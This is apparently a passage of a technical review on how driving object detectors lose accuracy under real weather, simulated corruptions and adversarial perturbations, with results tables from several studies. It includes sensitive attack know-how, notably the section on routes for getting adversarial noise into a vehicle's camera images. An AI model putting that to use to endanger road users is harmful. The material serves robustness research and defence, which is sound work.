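The PASCAL VOC scores use an IoU cut-off of 0.5, while the others are averaged over 0.5 and stricter cut-offs, so the first row is not fully comparable with the rest. Cityscapes and COCO use the same measure, and the loss is clearly larger on the Cityscapes street scenes. Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects.

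Replacing ResNet-50 in Faster R-CNN with the largest backbone tested raised the clean COCO score by 5.0 points and the corrupted score by 5.2. More elaborate detection stages on a ResNet-50 backbone also raised the clean score, but those detectors still lost about half of their clean score under corruption.

The size of the pixel change was a poor predictor of how much performance dropped. Across the corruptions on PASCAL VOC, larger changes went with slightly better performance (a correlation of 0.45). Fog and brightness shift every pixel but leave edges and local structure mostly intact. Impulse noise, which scatters very bright or dark pixels over the image, changes only a few values but reduces performance far more.

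"Severity 3" has no fixed meaning across benchmarks because studies set their severity levels differently. Lambertenghi and colleagues increased each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, made the last understandable setting level five, and divided the range below it into equal steps. Wu simply chose five values for each formula.

### Detectors trained in clear daylight

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) tested real weather instead of filters. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, with labels for cars, buses, trucks and people. They then tested them, without any further training, on ACDC, a set of street images taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. The table gives the clear-weather mAP at an IoU cut-off of 0.5 and the relative loss in each condition:

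| Detector | Clear mAP | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 28.0 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Every detector performs worst at night. Faster R-CNN has the smallest relative losses in rain, snow and at night, and Mahin and colleagues rank it as the most robust. But YOLO11m scored higher in clear weather and still had a higher average score in bad weather, 50.9 against Faster R-CNN's 45.0. DETR's clear-weather score is so low that its large losses are weak evidence about transformers in general.

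Some detectors scored higher in fog than in clear weather, which Mahin and colleagues' table records as a loss of zero. Faster R-CNN, for example, scored about 60.0 in fog and 55.9 in clear weather. Fog does not make road users easier to see, so the foggy images must be easier in some other way. One likely reason is that they are less crowded, with about 4 cars per image, compared with 11 in the clear BDD100K test images. The rain, snow and night images are similarly sparse. Every loss in the table therefore mixes the effect of weather with the effect of changing datasets, and the true effect of weather could be larger or smaller. Testing the detectors on clear-weather images of ACDC's own streets would help to separate the two effects.

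The losses also differ greatly between classes. For YOLO11m, they were:

| Class | Clear AP | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Objects in night images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 83.1 | 1% | 6% | 0% | 22% | 2,000 |
| Person | 63.9 | 10% | 24% | 10% | 35% | 829 |
| Bus | 62.3 | 0% | 52% | 58% | 78% | 57 |
| Truck | 63.4 | 0% | 21% | 38% | 91% | 22 |

Because mAP weights the four classes equally, the 79 buses and trucks in the night images count for as much as the 2,829 cars and people. If only cars and people counted, YOLO11m's loss at night would be 27% instead of 54%.

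Mahin and colleagues suggest that cars remain detectable because they are large and have a distinctive structure. This can't be the whole explanation, since buses are larger. The training images contain 139,549 cars and only 2,732 buses, which may matter more. Geography may too, since BDD100K comes from the United States and ACDC from Switzerland, where buses and trucks look different.

The figures for people rest on far more examples and still show a large drop in recall at night. YOLO11m's recall for people fell from 55% in clear weather to 36% at night, while its precision barely changed (75% and 74%), so it missed more people without reporting more who were not there. Faster R-CNN's recall for people fell from 59% to 39%. Its precision for cars also fell, from 48% to 18%, so it reported many cars that were not there.

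A vehicle might compensate for poor detection if the detector's confidence scores reflected it. Mahin and colleagues measured how reliable these scores were using the expected calibration error, the average gap between a detector's confidence and the share of its detections that are correct. The three YOLO models stayed below 0.03 in all conditions. Faster R-CNN's error rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and DETR's rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. But the measure covers only the boxes that a detector outputs. A missed pedestrian has no confidence score, so YOLO11m could miss 64% of the people at night and still have an error below 0.03.

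### Simulated weather against real weather

Michaelis and colleagues also tested real conditions, training and testing on BDD100K throughout to avoid a change of dataset. Their Faster R-CNN lost 28% of its score at night, 15% in snow and only 1% in rain. The night loss is close to the 30% that Faster R-CNN lost on cars and people in the ACDC test, although the scores use different IoU cut-offs. The rain losses are far apart, at 1% on BDD100K and 19% on ACDC. Michaelis and colleagues explain that BDD100K images labelled "rainy" often show only a wet road.

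For fog, the simulated losses are much larger than the real ones. Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on Foggy Cityscapes, which applies the distance-based formula to Cityscapes images:

| Fog density β (per metre) | Distance at which 5% of contrast remains | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 17% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 31% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 49% |

The same type of detector showed no drop in performance in the real fog of ACDC. This does not prove that the simulation exaggerates the effect of fog, because the real images show different streets and fog of unknown density. Differences in labelling may also contribute to the gap. Simulated foggy images keep every label from the clear originals, including those of distant people who are almost invisible in the fog. In real fog, an annotator may never label a pedestrian who is invisible, and missing that pedestrian then does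 not lower the detector's score.

Michaelis and colleagues nevertheless see a connection between simulated and real conditions, because a change in training that helped against the 15 corruptions also helped in real rain and snow and at night. This supports using simulated corruptions to compare detectors, but gives little reason to expect a detector's performance to drop by the same amount on the road.

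### What happened to driving

A small error repeated in every frame might change what the vehicle does, even though an error in a single frame may not. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested how perturbations affect both individual images and driving, though not with object detectors. For individual images they used SegFormer, which assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. For driving they used DAVE-2, a network that turns the camera image directly into steering and throttle commands. It drove in the Udacity simulator and in a simulator of the Donkey Car, a small remote-controlled vehicle. In each simulator, they tested each perturbation on ten roads at five intensities, for a total of 50 drives per perturbation. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took longer than 200 seconds.

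| Perturbation | SegFormer's mean IoU | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| Motion blur | 0.63 | 84% | 94% |
| Defocus | 0.57 | 96% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 0.59 | 66% | 98% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Frosted glass | 0.62 | 70% | 94% |
| Splatter | 0.65 | 58% | 66% |

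Snow caused 35 failures in the Udacity simulator, all of them lane departures, but only two in the Donkey Car simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute such differences to how each simulator models the car's movement, but they also trained a separate DAVE-2 for each simulator, which may have contributed. In either case, results from one simulator are not enough to establish that a kind of weather is dangerous.

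A perturbation's effect on image analysis did not predict its effect on driving. Gaussian noise lowered SegFormer's score by about a third, but most drives still reached the end. Splatter barely affected SegFormer but made DAVE-2 fail in more than a third of the drives in both simulators. SegFormer and DAVE-2 are different networks doing different tasks, so these results do not directly show how perception errors affect driving, but they are still a reason for caution about inferring road safety from mAP alone.

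Perturbations could make driving worse even when the car completed the drive. With Gaussian noise in the Udacity simulator, the car's jitter within its lane rose from 2.8% to 44.8% in successful drives. In the same simulator, most failures under JPEG compression and all failures under motion blur were drives that ran out of time.

Udacity can also render weather in the simulated world instead of drawing it over the camera image. In a test on other roads, DAVE-2 completed 64% of drives in clear conditions, 42% in rendered rain, 35% in rendered snow and 14% in rendered fog. Rendered fog was worse than rendered snow, although the fog filter had been milder than the snow filter. The order of harm among filters may therefore not hold for rendered weather, though the roads and training data also differed between the tests.

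### Open-vocabulary detectors under mild and strong degradation

Wu applied noise, blur, gamma correction and compression to 5,000 COCO images and prompted six open-vocabulary detectors with all 80 class names. The detectors included OWL-ViT, its successor OWLv2, Grounding DINO, and Detic, which learns many of its classes from images without bounding-box labels.

The scores on the original images are an unsafe baseline. The smaller OWLv2 scored 31.2 on them but 36.9 after a slight brightening, and brightening can hardly add almost six points. The original images may have gone through a different set-up. The mildest level of each perturbation is a safer reference, and the table uses it to calculate the losses:

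| Detector | Noise, σ = 10 | Noise, σ = 50 | Loss | Blur, 4 pixels | Blur, 12 pixels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT B/32 | 23.1 | 11.9 | 48% | 18.8 | 10.2 | 46% |
| OWL-ViT B/16 | 23.3 | 9.0 | 61% | 19.0 | 9.4 | 51% |
| OWLv2 B/16 | 35.3 | 19.9 | 44% | 33.9 | 22.5 | 34% |
| OWLv2 L/14 | 35.7 | 28.2 | 21% | 35.2 | 26.0 | 26% |
| Grounding DINO, smaller | 29.9 | 18.1 | 39% | 28.7 | 15.1 | 47% |
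| Detic | 21.4 | 8.5 | 60% | 19.8 | 8.7 | 56% |

Wu concludes that mild degradation has little effect and that all models drop sharply under strong degradation. The sharp drop is clearest under compression, where Grounding DINO's score fell from 30.4 at JPEG quality 80 to 23.5 at quality 20, and then to 1.6 at quality 0, the lowest setting. Under noise, its score fell steadily, by about three points for each increase of 10 in σ. Gamma correction did little harm at any level, as expected, because it preserves the order of brightness.

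### Feature collapse and the backbone

*Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) examines where in the detector the loss arises by comparing 45 versions of six open-vocabulary detectors on COCO images with pixelation, simulated air turbulence and motion blur. Pixelation at severity s shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 2<sup>s</sup> and then enlarges the image again, so severity 3 leaves one pixel for every 64 in the original.

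The table shows the share of clean mAP that some of the models kept. GLIP and GLEE are open-vocabulary detectors, and MM-Grounding-DINO is an open reimplementation of Grounding DINO.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | Pixelation | Turbulence | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World L | convolutional | 45.4 | 22% | 32% | 60% |
| GLEE-Lite | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 53.7 | 50% | 27% | 58% |
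| GLIP-T | Swin-T | 46.6 | 56% | 39% | 63% |
| MM-Grounding-DINO-T | Swin-T | 50.4 | 58% | 38% | 65% |
| GLIP-L | Swin-L | 51.2 | 67% | 51% | 70% |
| MM-Grounding-DINO-L | Swin-L | 53.0 | 71% | 54% | 73% |
| GLEE-Plus | Swin-L | 60.3 | 70% | 53% | 71% |

The three detectors with a Swin-L backbone differ in design and training data but kept nearly the same share. GLEE-Lite and GLEE-Plus kept very different shares, although they have the same design. This agrees with what Michaelis and colleagues found for Faster R-CNN in 2019 and with Wu's results, in which the larger OWLv2 was the most robust.

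Pathak and colleagues recorded the features of clean and degraded images at several depths of the backbone and plotted them in two dimensions to see where degradation affected them. They use the term "feature collapse" when the degraded images formed a separate cluster from the clean ones. This was strongest in the shallow layers, which respond to edges and fine texture, while the two groups overlapped more in deeper layers. The convolutional layers after the backbone had little effect on the separation, but the stage that mixes features from several scales with the text brought the groups closer together. Backbones of similar depth showed similar patterns, which Pathak and colleagues take as the reason for their similar robustness.

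That reading depends on judging overlap by eye in plots that can distort distances. The paper's results also include an exception to its claim that training contributes little. With the same backbone, GLEE-Plus kept 82% of its score under pixelation after its first training stage but only 70% after its third. Its score on clean images rose from 44.0 to 60.3 between those stages, so the fully trained version still scored higher on pixelated images.

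Adding phrases such as "in a low-resolution cityscape" to the prompts made only a marginal difference to GLIP's performance on pixelated images. The content of the image mattered much more. Detection degraded more for objects smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels than for large ones, and robustness fell once an image contained more than about three objects. Images of busy streets with distant pedestrians have both problems.

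It is less clear whether feature collapse explains losses in real weather. In BDD100K, Pathak and colleagues found that overcast images formed distinct clusters, while rain and snow showed little or no collapse. But GLIP-T, before any training on driving images, scored highest on overcast images (47.4) and lowest on rainy ones (41.7) among the weather categories they list. BDD100K does not pair bad-weather images with clear-weather images of the same streets, so the clusters may partly reflect different scenes.

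## Optimised and general perturbations compared

A detector can keep half its accuracy under heavy sensor noise that changes most pixel values by more than 8 levels, yet lose almost all of it under adversarial noise limited to changes of 8 levels. Much of this gap appears even in a simple detector that only adds up weighted pixel values.

### A linear score under both kinds of noise

Suppose a detector computes its "pedestrian" score as s = w·x + b, where x holds the pixel values, w holds one weight per value and b is a constant. A sigmoid turns s into a confidence. Noise δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of each weight times the change in its pixel value.

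An attacker who may change each value by at most ε lowers the values with positive weights and raises the values with negative weights. Every term in the sum is then negative:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} w\cdot\delta=-\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|=-\epsilon\|w\|_1$$

Random noise of the same size moves each value up or down by ε with equal probability. Most of the terms cancel, so the average change is zero. The variances of the terms add up, which gives a standard deviation of

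$$\mathrm{sd}(w\cdot\delta)=\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}=\epsilon\|w\|_2$$

The worst-case change is therefore ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times the typical random change. For d pixel values, this ratio ranges from 1, if the score depends on only one of them, to √d, if all weights have the same magnitude.

A colour crop of a pedestrian, 64 pixels high and 32 wide, has 64 × 32 × 3 = 6,144 values. Suppose every weight is 0.05 or −0.05, the budget is 2/255, and the clean score is 1.5, which gives a confidence of 0.82. The attack lowers the score by (2/255) × 6,144 × 0.05 = 2.41, to −0.91, and the confidence falls to 0.29. Under random noise with the same budget, the change in score has a standard deviation of (2/255) × 0.05 × √6,144 ≈ 0.03, and a change of that size leaves the confidence between about 0.81 and 0.82. The attack changes the score by √6,144 ≈ 78 times this standard deviation.

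The attacker must change each value by about 1.2 levels to bring the confidence down to 0.5. Random noise would have to be about 98 levels for a typical draw to move the score that far, and half of those draws would raise the score instead.

Fog follows neither formula, because it changes neighbouring pixels together. In the standard fog model, a fraction c of the contrast remains and the rest of the light is uniform. If the positive and negative weights cancel and b is zero, the uniform light has no effect on the score, which shrinks from s to c·s. At 50 metres in the fog of the earlier example, c is 0.37, so the score drops from 1.5 to 0.55 and the confidence to 0.63. With a fog brightness of 200, a coat with a pixel value of 60 brightens by 88 levels, so the fog does less harm than the attack even though this change is 44 times the attacker's budget.

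### Where real detectors depart from the formula

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to adversarial perturbations for linear and quadratic classifiers. Deep networks are neither, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, examined how much of this result holds when the boundary between two classes is curved. They measured perturbations by their L2 norm and defined r* as the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. If the boundary bends only slightly near the image, noise in a random direction has to be about √d times as long as r* to change the answer, where d is the number of input dimensions.

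They also studied a case between the two extremes, in which the attacker may search only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The required length is then

$$\|r_S^*\|_2\approx\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\ \|r^*\|_2$$

An attacker restricted to 1% of the input's d dimensions needs noise only 10 times as long as the unrestricted minimum. On the classifier VGG-19, where √d is about 400, the measured length under this restriction averaged 1.04 times the predicted length. In another demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues built the noise entirely from shifted and resized copies of "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The image looked unchanged, but the network misclassified it. Noise can therefore still work when its form is mostly determined by something other than the attacker's choice.

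*Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other random noise, including sparse and correlated noise. All three papers concern classifiers, which differ from detectors in several ways.

One difference is that the gradient, which plays the role of w in a deep network, has values that vary greatly in size. If only a tenth of the 6,144 values in the crop mattered, and mattered equally, the ratio would be 25 instead of 78. The gradient also changes as the image changes.

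A detector also scores thousands of candidates at once, and noise can create a false pedestrian by raising only one of them above the detection threshold. If each of 10,000 empty candidates had a 0.01% chance of crossing the threshold under random noise, the detector would report an average of one false object per image. Random noise can therefore reduce a detector's precision more than one would expect from the calculation for a single score.

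### Equal-sized noise on Faster R-CNN

The cleanest test applies random and adversarial noise of the same strength to the detector's input images. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* compares four versions of the TOG attack with Gaussian noise and with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, using Faster R-CNN on BDD100K driving images. It measures strength as the root-mean-square change per value and tests strengths from 0.25 to 16 brightness levels.

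On the driving images, random noise had no effect up to a strength of 4 levels and caused only slight losses beyond that, while the attacks reduced AP steadily as their strength grew. The difference was larger on PASCAL VOC, where all four attacks brought AP close to zero at 4 levels, the strength at which random noise first reduced it. The comparison slightly favours the random noise, because TOG caps the change to each value at the stated strength, so its root-mean-square change cannot exceed that of the Gaussian noise.

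This Faster R-CNN represents each class by a binary code instead of a single output. The change lowered AP on clean images by at most 0.6 points, but it may affect how the detector responds to attacks. Earlier experiments on unmodified detectors gave similar results. Xie and colleagues found that their DAG noise did almost no damage once shuffled, and Jayasundara and colleagues found that random noise hardly affected DINO.

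### OpenPilot and stop signs

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of noise on two systems in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*. The first was OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system from Comma.ai, whose neural network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. They added the noise only to the part of the image that showed this vehicle. The second was a YOLOv8 detector trained to find only stop signs. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

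| Noise | Distance error, vehicle within 20 m | Distance error, 60 to 80 m | Stop-sign mAP | Stop-sign recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.3 m | 0.1 m | 70.5 | 63.1 |
| FGSM | 18.3 m | 4.7 m | 72.7 | 61.0 |
| Auto-PGD | 34.5 m | 8.5 m | 95.1 | 89.3 |

As expected, Auto-PGD caused larger errors in OpenPilot than Gaussian noise did. Under Auto-PGD, the network overestimated the distance to a nearby vehicle by about 34 metres on average, while Gaussian noise barely changed its estimate. Errors were largest at close range, probably because a near vehicle fills more of the image and gives the attacker more pixels to change.

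For stop signs the order is reversed, and Gaussian noise did far more harm than Auto-PGD. Chen and colleagues suggest that Auto-PGD, the stronger attack, had a limited effect because the task has only one class. That explanation is incomplete, because FGSM did much more damage to the same single-class detector. With the same budget and loss, a search with many steps should do at least about as well as a search with one. False detections do not explain the result either, since precision under Auto-PGD stayed at 99.0%. It is more likely that the noise sizes, which Chen and colleagues do not state, were unequal, or that the loss did not suit the detector. The stop-sign results are therefore poor evidence that random noise is more dangerous than optimised noise.

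### Snow against a patch on KITTI

Tests on KITTI, a set of German street images, show how much the comparison depends on the choice of attack. The attack in this table, DPatch, is a small visible patch computed with the detector's weights, whereas the simulated snow and Gaussian noise cover the whole image.

| Detector | Clean mAP | Patch | Snow | Gaussian noise | Pedestrian AP, clean | Pedestrian AP, patch | Pedestrian AP, snow |
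|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 51.1 | 43.0 | 34.0 | 40.4 | 40.2 | 40.1 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv4 | 60.3 | 59.7 | 36.8 | 52.6 | 55.3 | 54.3 | 27.3 |
| SSD | 56.8 | 41.0 | 42.4 | 43.8 | 42.0 | 3.1 | 33.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 83.2 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 49.6 | 79.6 | 77.6 | 34.3 |
| CenterNet | 82.5 | 73.4 | 65.5 | 69.4 | 68.7 | 61.5 | 47.5 |
| FCOS | 85.4 | 69.9 | 56.1 | 67.2 | 78.2 | 65.7 | 50.8 |

Snow lowered mAP more than the patch did for every detector except SSD. Faster R-CNN lost 6 points with the patch and 37 in snow, where its AP for cyclists fell from 80.2 to 32.5. The patch leaves most of the image untouched, so these results do not show that snow is worse than optimised attacks in general. In the earlier chapters' tests on other datasets, faint optimised noise across the whole image reduced Faster R-CNN's accuracy to almost zero.

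The class scores matter because two perturbations can produce a similar mAP but affect individual classes differently. SSD's mAP was almost the same under the patch (41.0) as in snow (42.4). It lost some accuracy on every class in snow, whereas under the patch its AP dropped by only one point for cars but fell from 42.0 to 3.1 for pedestrians.

### Searching for the worst natural perturbation

Blur and colour shifts are general perturbations when they arise by accident, but an attacker or a tester can search for their most harmful versions. In *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues searched for such perturbations against detectors that combine images from several cameras around a vehicle and place objects on a map seen from above. The search can shift and stretch each camera's image by up to 10%, change its hue,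 saturation and brightness, or choose the angle and direction of motion blur of a fixed strength. With six cameras, it adjusts between 12 and 24 numbers, compared with millions of pixel values.

The benchmark they used, nuScenes, counts a detection as correct if its centre on the map is close enough to the true centre. This makes mAP a poor guide for a search, because it stays constant until a box crosses the limit. Wang and colleagues instead maximise

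$$L=\sum_{v}\min\Big(\min_u D(\hat y_u,y_v),\ \tau\Big)$$

D is the distance between a true object v and a predicted box u of the same class, and τ is the distance limit. With τ at 2 metres, a pedestrian whose nearest box is 0.5 metres away adds 0.5 to the total. If blur moves the box to 1.8 metres, the pedestrian adds 1.8, although the detection still counts as correct. An undetected pedestrian adds 2. The search, which needs no gradients, divides the range of each setting into thirds, tries the middle of each part, and subdivides the parts that look most promising.

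On five sampled frames, they compared the search with fixed perturbations at full strength and with the worst of up to 2,000 random settings. The table gives the average number of correctly matched objects per frame for PETR, one of the detectors, with its VoVNet backbone:

| Perturbation | None | Fixed, full strength | Worst random setting | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shift | 36.4 | 27.2 to 31.0 | 27.6 | 26.0 |
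| Stretch and shift | 36.4 | 13.4 to 23.4 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| Motion blur | 36.4 | 30.4 to 31.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

For motion blur, the worst random perturbation does much more damage than the fixed one, and optimisation adds little. Most of the damage therefore comes from selecting the worst case, whether by random trials or by optimisation. Random trials work fairly well here because 2,000 of them cover most of the possibilities when there are only a dozen settings. With full-image pixel noise, they would have almost no chance of finding the attack, which in the linear example lies almost 80 standard deviations from the average draw.

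A larger test used all 6,019 validation frames and a small version of the detector BEVFormer. Wang and colleagues optimised the perturbation on only two frames per scene and reused it for the others. Without information from earlier frames, BEVFormer's mAP fell from 0.132 to about 0.007 under all three optimised perturbations, and to between 0.112 and 0.122 under the most damaging of five random settings per frame. With information from earlier frames, motion blur lowered mAP from 0.370 to 0.255 when optimised and to 0.299 when random. These gaps overstate the value of optimisation because the optimised settings came from a long search and the random ones from only five trials.

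Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. In their smaller benchmark, where every frame had its own optimised colour shift, the mAP of the same BEVFormer version, which does not use earlier frames, fell only from 0.189 to 0.108. A reused perturbation should be weaker than one optimised for each frame, but it was many times stronger. Another detector, BEVDet, scored exactly zero under all three optimised perturbations, although earlier work had found it fairly resistant to natural corruption. Wang and colleagues suggest that the way BEVDet alters its training images may be responsible. An error in the set-up could also produce a zero in every test, so the result needs repeating.

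### What a fair comparison holds equal

Optimised noise is naturally compared first with random noise of equal size, but the measure of size matters. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8 levels has the same root-mean-square change as random steps of exactly 8 levels up or down. However, about 30% of its values change by more than 8 levels, which would exceed an attacker's limit of 8. Random steps at the full limit are a better control for FGSM, because they match both its largest and its total change. Shuffling the attacker's own noise is better still for attacks whose changes vary in size.

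Fog and blur cannot be matched to an attack by the size of the pixel changes, because fog that a driver would barely notice can change every pixel by far more than any attack budget allows. A tester can instead match the perturbations by visibility, for example by asking people how easily they can still recognise a pedestrian, or leave them unmatched and report how accuracy falls over a range of strengths for each. The result of comparing a single severity of snow with a single attack budget depends mostly on how the tester set the two scales.

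The images, classes and confidence thresholds should also be the same. If the images show different streets, that difference can distort the result, as it may have with the ACDC images. An open-vocabulary detector should receive the full list of road users in both conditions. Because AP does not depend on a chosen confidence threshold, a tester should also report recall at a fixed one.

The difference in search effort is easy to overlook. An attack keeps the worst noise found in ten or a hundred steps, whereas a corruption benchmark usually draws the noise once. Testing several random draws and reporting both the average and the worst result would separate the effect of many tries from the effect of using gradients.

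A road-scene experiment that follows these rules would be fairly simple. It would test Faster R-CNN and Grounding DINO on the same street images and classes, under random-sign noise, PGD noise at the same budget, and several strengths of blur and fog. Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of noise on other networks. Pathak and colleagues compared many open-vocabulary detectors, but only under general perturbations.

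### Different failures and different averages

General perturbations tend to make a detector miss objects that were already hard to see. Mahin and colleagues found, for example, that YOLO11m missed more people at night without producing more false detections of people. Small, distant and dark figures are missed first, and a large pedestrian close to the vehicle is usually among the last. Optimised noise follows no such order unless the attacker's objective creates one. It can make the detector miss the nearest pedestrian but still detect the parked cars, or report obstacles on an empty road.

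In the equal-strength tests on Faster R-CNN, stronger vanishing noise also raised the detector's confidence that the objects were background. A vehicle that slows down when its confidence scores are low would get no warning of such an error.

Average scores do not show these differences. On BDD100K, TOG's untargeted, vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling attacks all lowered AP by similar amounts, although vanishing attacks make the detector miss road users and fabrication attacks make it detect ones that aren't there. The same paper attacked SegFormer, which labels every pixel, with noise designed to change the labels of "car" pixels only. At a strength of 16 levels, SegFormer kept 70% of its usual score under this attack, against 3% under PGD, so the attack on cars looks mild when judged by the average.

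A detector's average miss rate across weather and lighting conditions is fairly easy to interpret if each condition is weighted by how often it occurs in real driving. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians on clear days, 20% in rain and 40% at night, and these conditions make up 70%, 10% and 20% of its encounters with pedestrians. It then misses 13.5% overall. The usual corruption benchmarks do not measure this overall rate, because they weight all corruptions and severities equally.

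Attacks have no natural frequency that could be used to weight them in an overall miss rate. If an attack that hides 95% of pedestrians affected one encounter in a million, it would raise the overall miss rate by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. But an attacker can choose when and where to attack, so that rate is a poor measure of the danger to the person in front of the vehicle at that time.

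A score under attack also depends as much on the attack as on the detector. The detection transformer DETA, for example, did fairly well under the standard version of AFOG but failed under the vanishing version. A high score under attack shows only that one attack did not find a perturbation that badly degrades detection. A score in fog, by contrast, measures performance on a fixed set of foggy images, so a better attack algorithm would not lower it.

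### Does robustness to one predict robustness to the other?

In theory, a network that withstands more adversarial noise should also withstand more fine random noise. If the decision boundary is nearly flat, the network can withstand about √d times as much random noise as adversarial noise, where d is the number of values in the input image. For a fixed image size, doubling the distance to the boundary therefore doubles both limits. This argument does not cover fog, snow or blur, which remove or distort the signal in ways largely unrelated to the nearest boundary.

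The KITTI results are compatible with this but too few to confirm it. Ranking the six detectors by the share of clean mAP they kept gives a correlation of 0.43 between the patch and Gaussian noise, and of −0.54 between the patch and snow. With six detectors, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be clearly distinguishable from chance. YOLOv4 kept 99% of its clean mAP under the patch but only 61% in snow, while SSD kept 72% under the patch and 75% in snow.

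Open-vocabulary detectors show a similar mismatch. YOLO-World resisted Liang and colleagues' patches much better than Grounding DINO did, but it lost a far larger share of its accuracy to pixelation than MM-Grounding-DINO did.

Larger models tend to withstand general perturbations better. Across the detectors that Pathak and colleagues tested on COCO, the correlation between model size and the share of accuracy kept was 0.68 for pixelation, 0.78 for air turbulence and 0.77 for motion blur. The amount of pre-training data correlated more weakly, at 0.35 to 0.42. Size gave little protection against the vanishing version of AFOG, which defeated even a detector with over a billion parameters.

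The classes most vulnerable to optimised noise also differ from those most vulnerable to general perturbations. Pathak and colleagues found that stop signs were among the easiest COCO objects to detect after pixelation. Robustness rose with the average size of a class's objects and had almost no correlation with how often the class appeared. In Teli and Oh's tests of universal noise on Faster R-CNN, stop signs ranked last among the classes as the noise grew, and the ranking largely followed the number of training examples. The two groups used different detectors, but their results suggest that a class's robustness to pixelation does not guarantee its robustness to adversarial noise.

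For a more direct test, Chen and colleagues retrained their networks on images with one kind of noise and tested them on another. The table gives some of the results as the distance error for vehicles within 20 metres. The patch attacks are CAP, which changes the area around the vehicle ahead, and RP2, which imitates stickers on a stop sign.

| Retrained on | Distance error under Auto-PGD | Stop-sign mAP, Gaussian noise | Stop-sign mAP, FGSM |
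|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5 m | 70.5 | 72.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 7.4 m | not tested | 89.3 |
| FGSM | 16.8 m | 94.5 | not tested |
| Auto-PGD | not tested | 98.9 | 85.6 |
| Patch attacks | 7.8 m | 55.1 | 40.8 |

Training on Gaussian noise reduced the distance error under Auto-PGD more than training on FGSM did. Training on FGSM or Auto-PGD also helped against Gaussian noise. For stop signs, however, training on RP2 made the detector worse against both Gaussian noise and FGSM, so training on one optimised attack does not always help against other perturbations.

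These gains probably overstate the link. Chen and colleagues appear to have tested the retrained networks on noise computed against the original ones. This test measures whether old noise still works after retraining, but an attacker with the new weights could compute fresh noise. They also don't report results for a network retrained on clean copies of the same images, so some of the improvement may come from extra training.

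## Whether the attacks work on the road

A fall in mAP shows that a detector is less accurate on altered image files. To endanger someone on the road, an attacker must also get the noise into the images that the vehicle's detector receives. If the attacker prints a pattern on an object, the pattern must still work when a moving camera photographs it. The detector's errors must then change how the vehicle drives.

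### Access to the image

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers added noise to stored image files. On the road, an attacker would have to alter the images between the camera's sensor and the detector.

In *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) connected a device between a USB camera and the detection system to add one universal perturbation to every image. They report that their noise produced more false boxes than competing attacks. The attacker doesn't have to break into the computer that runs the detector, but needs physical access to the camera's connection and the detector's weights to optimise the perturbation.

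Other routes differ in what the attacker must reach:

| Route | What the attacker must reach | Faint noise over the whole image? |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the vehicle's computer | The computer | Yes |
| Device on the camera's connection | The cable, in person | Yes, most easily one fixed pattern |
| False images sent over the car's internal network | The network | Yes, if the attacker can alter live images |
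| Pattern on the lens | The outside of the camera | No, the lens blurs fine detail |
| Print on an object | The object | No, it covers only the object |

*STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) covers attacks through the vehicle's network. *The Translucent Patch* uses a pattern on the camera lens, meant to hide every object of one class while leaving other classes detectable.

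Manufacturers can make some of these routes harder to use. eeNews Europe's *MIPI security framework protects image data* describes a standard for camera links that protects the integrity of image data from the sensor chip to the processor. A device on the cable could then change pixels undetected only if it had the secret key. Malicious software on the processor could still change them undetected, because it would act after the integrity check.

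An attacker who controls the image data also has simpler options, such as replaying a recording of an empty road. The main advantage of faint noise is that the images still look normal and match the vehicle's movement, so investigators might mistake the failure for an ordinary detector error. An attacker who doesn't care about being discovered gains little from using faint noise.

### Printed stop signs in 2017

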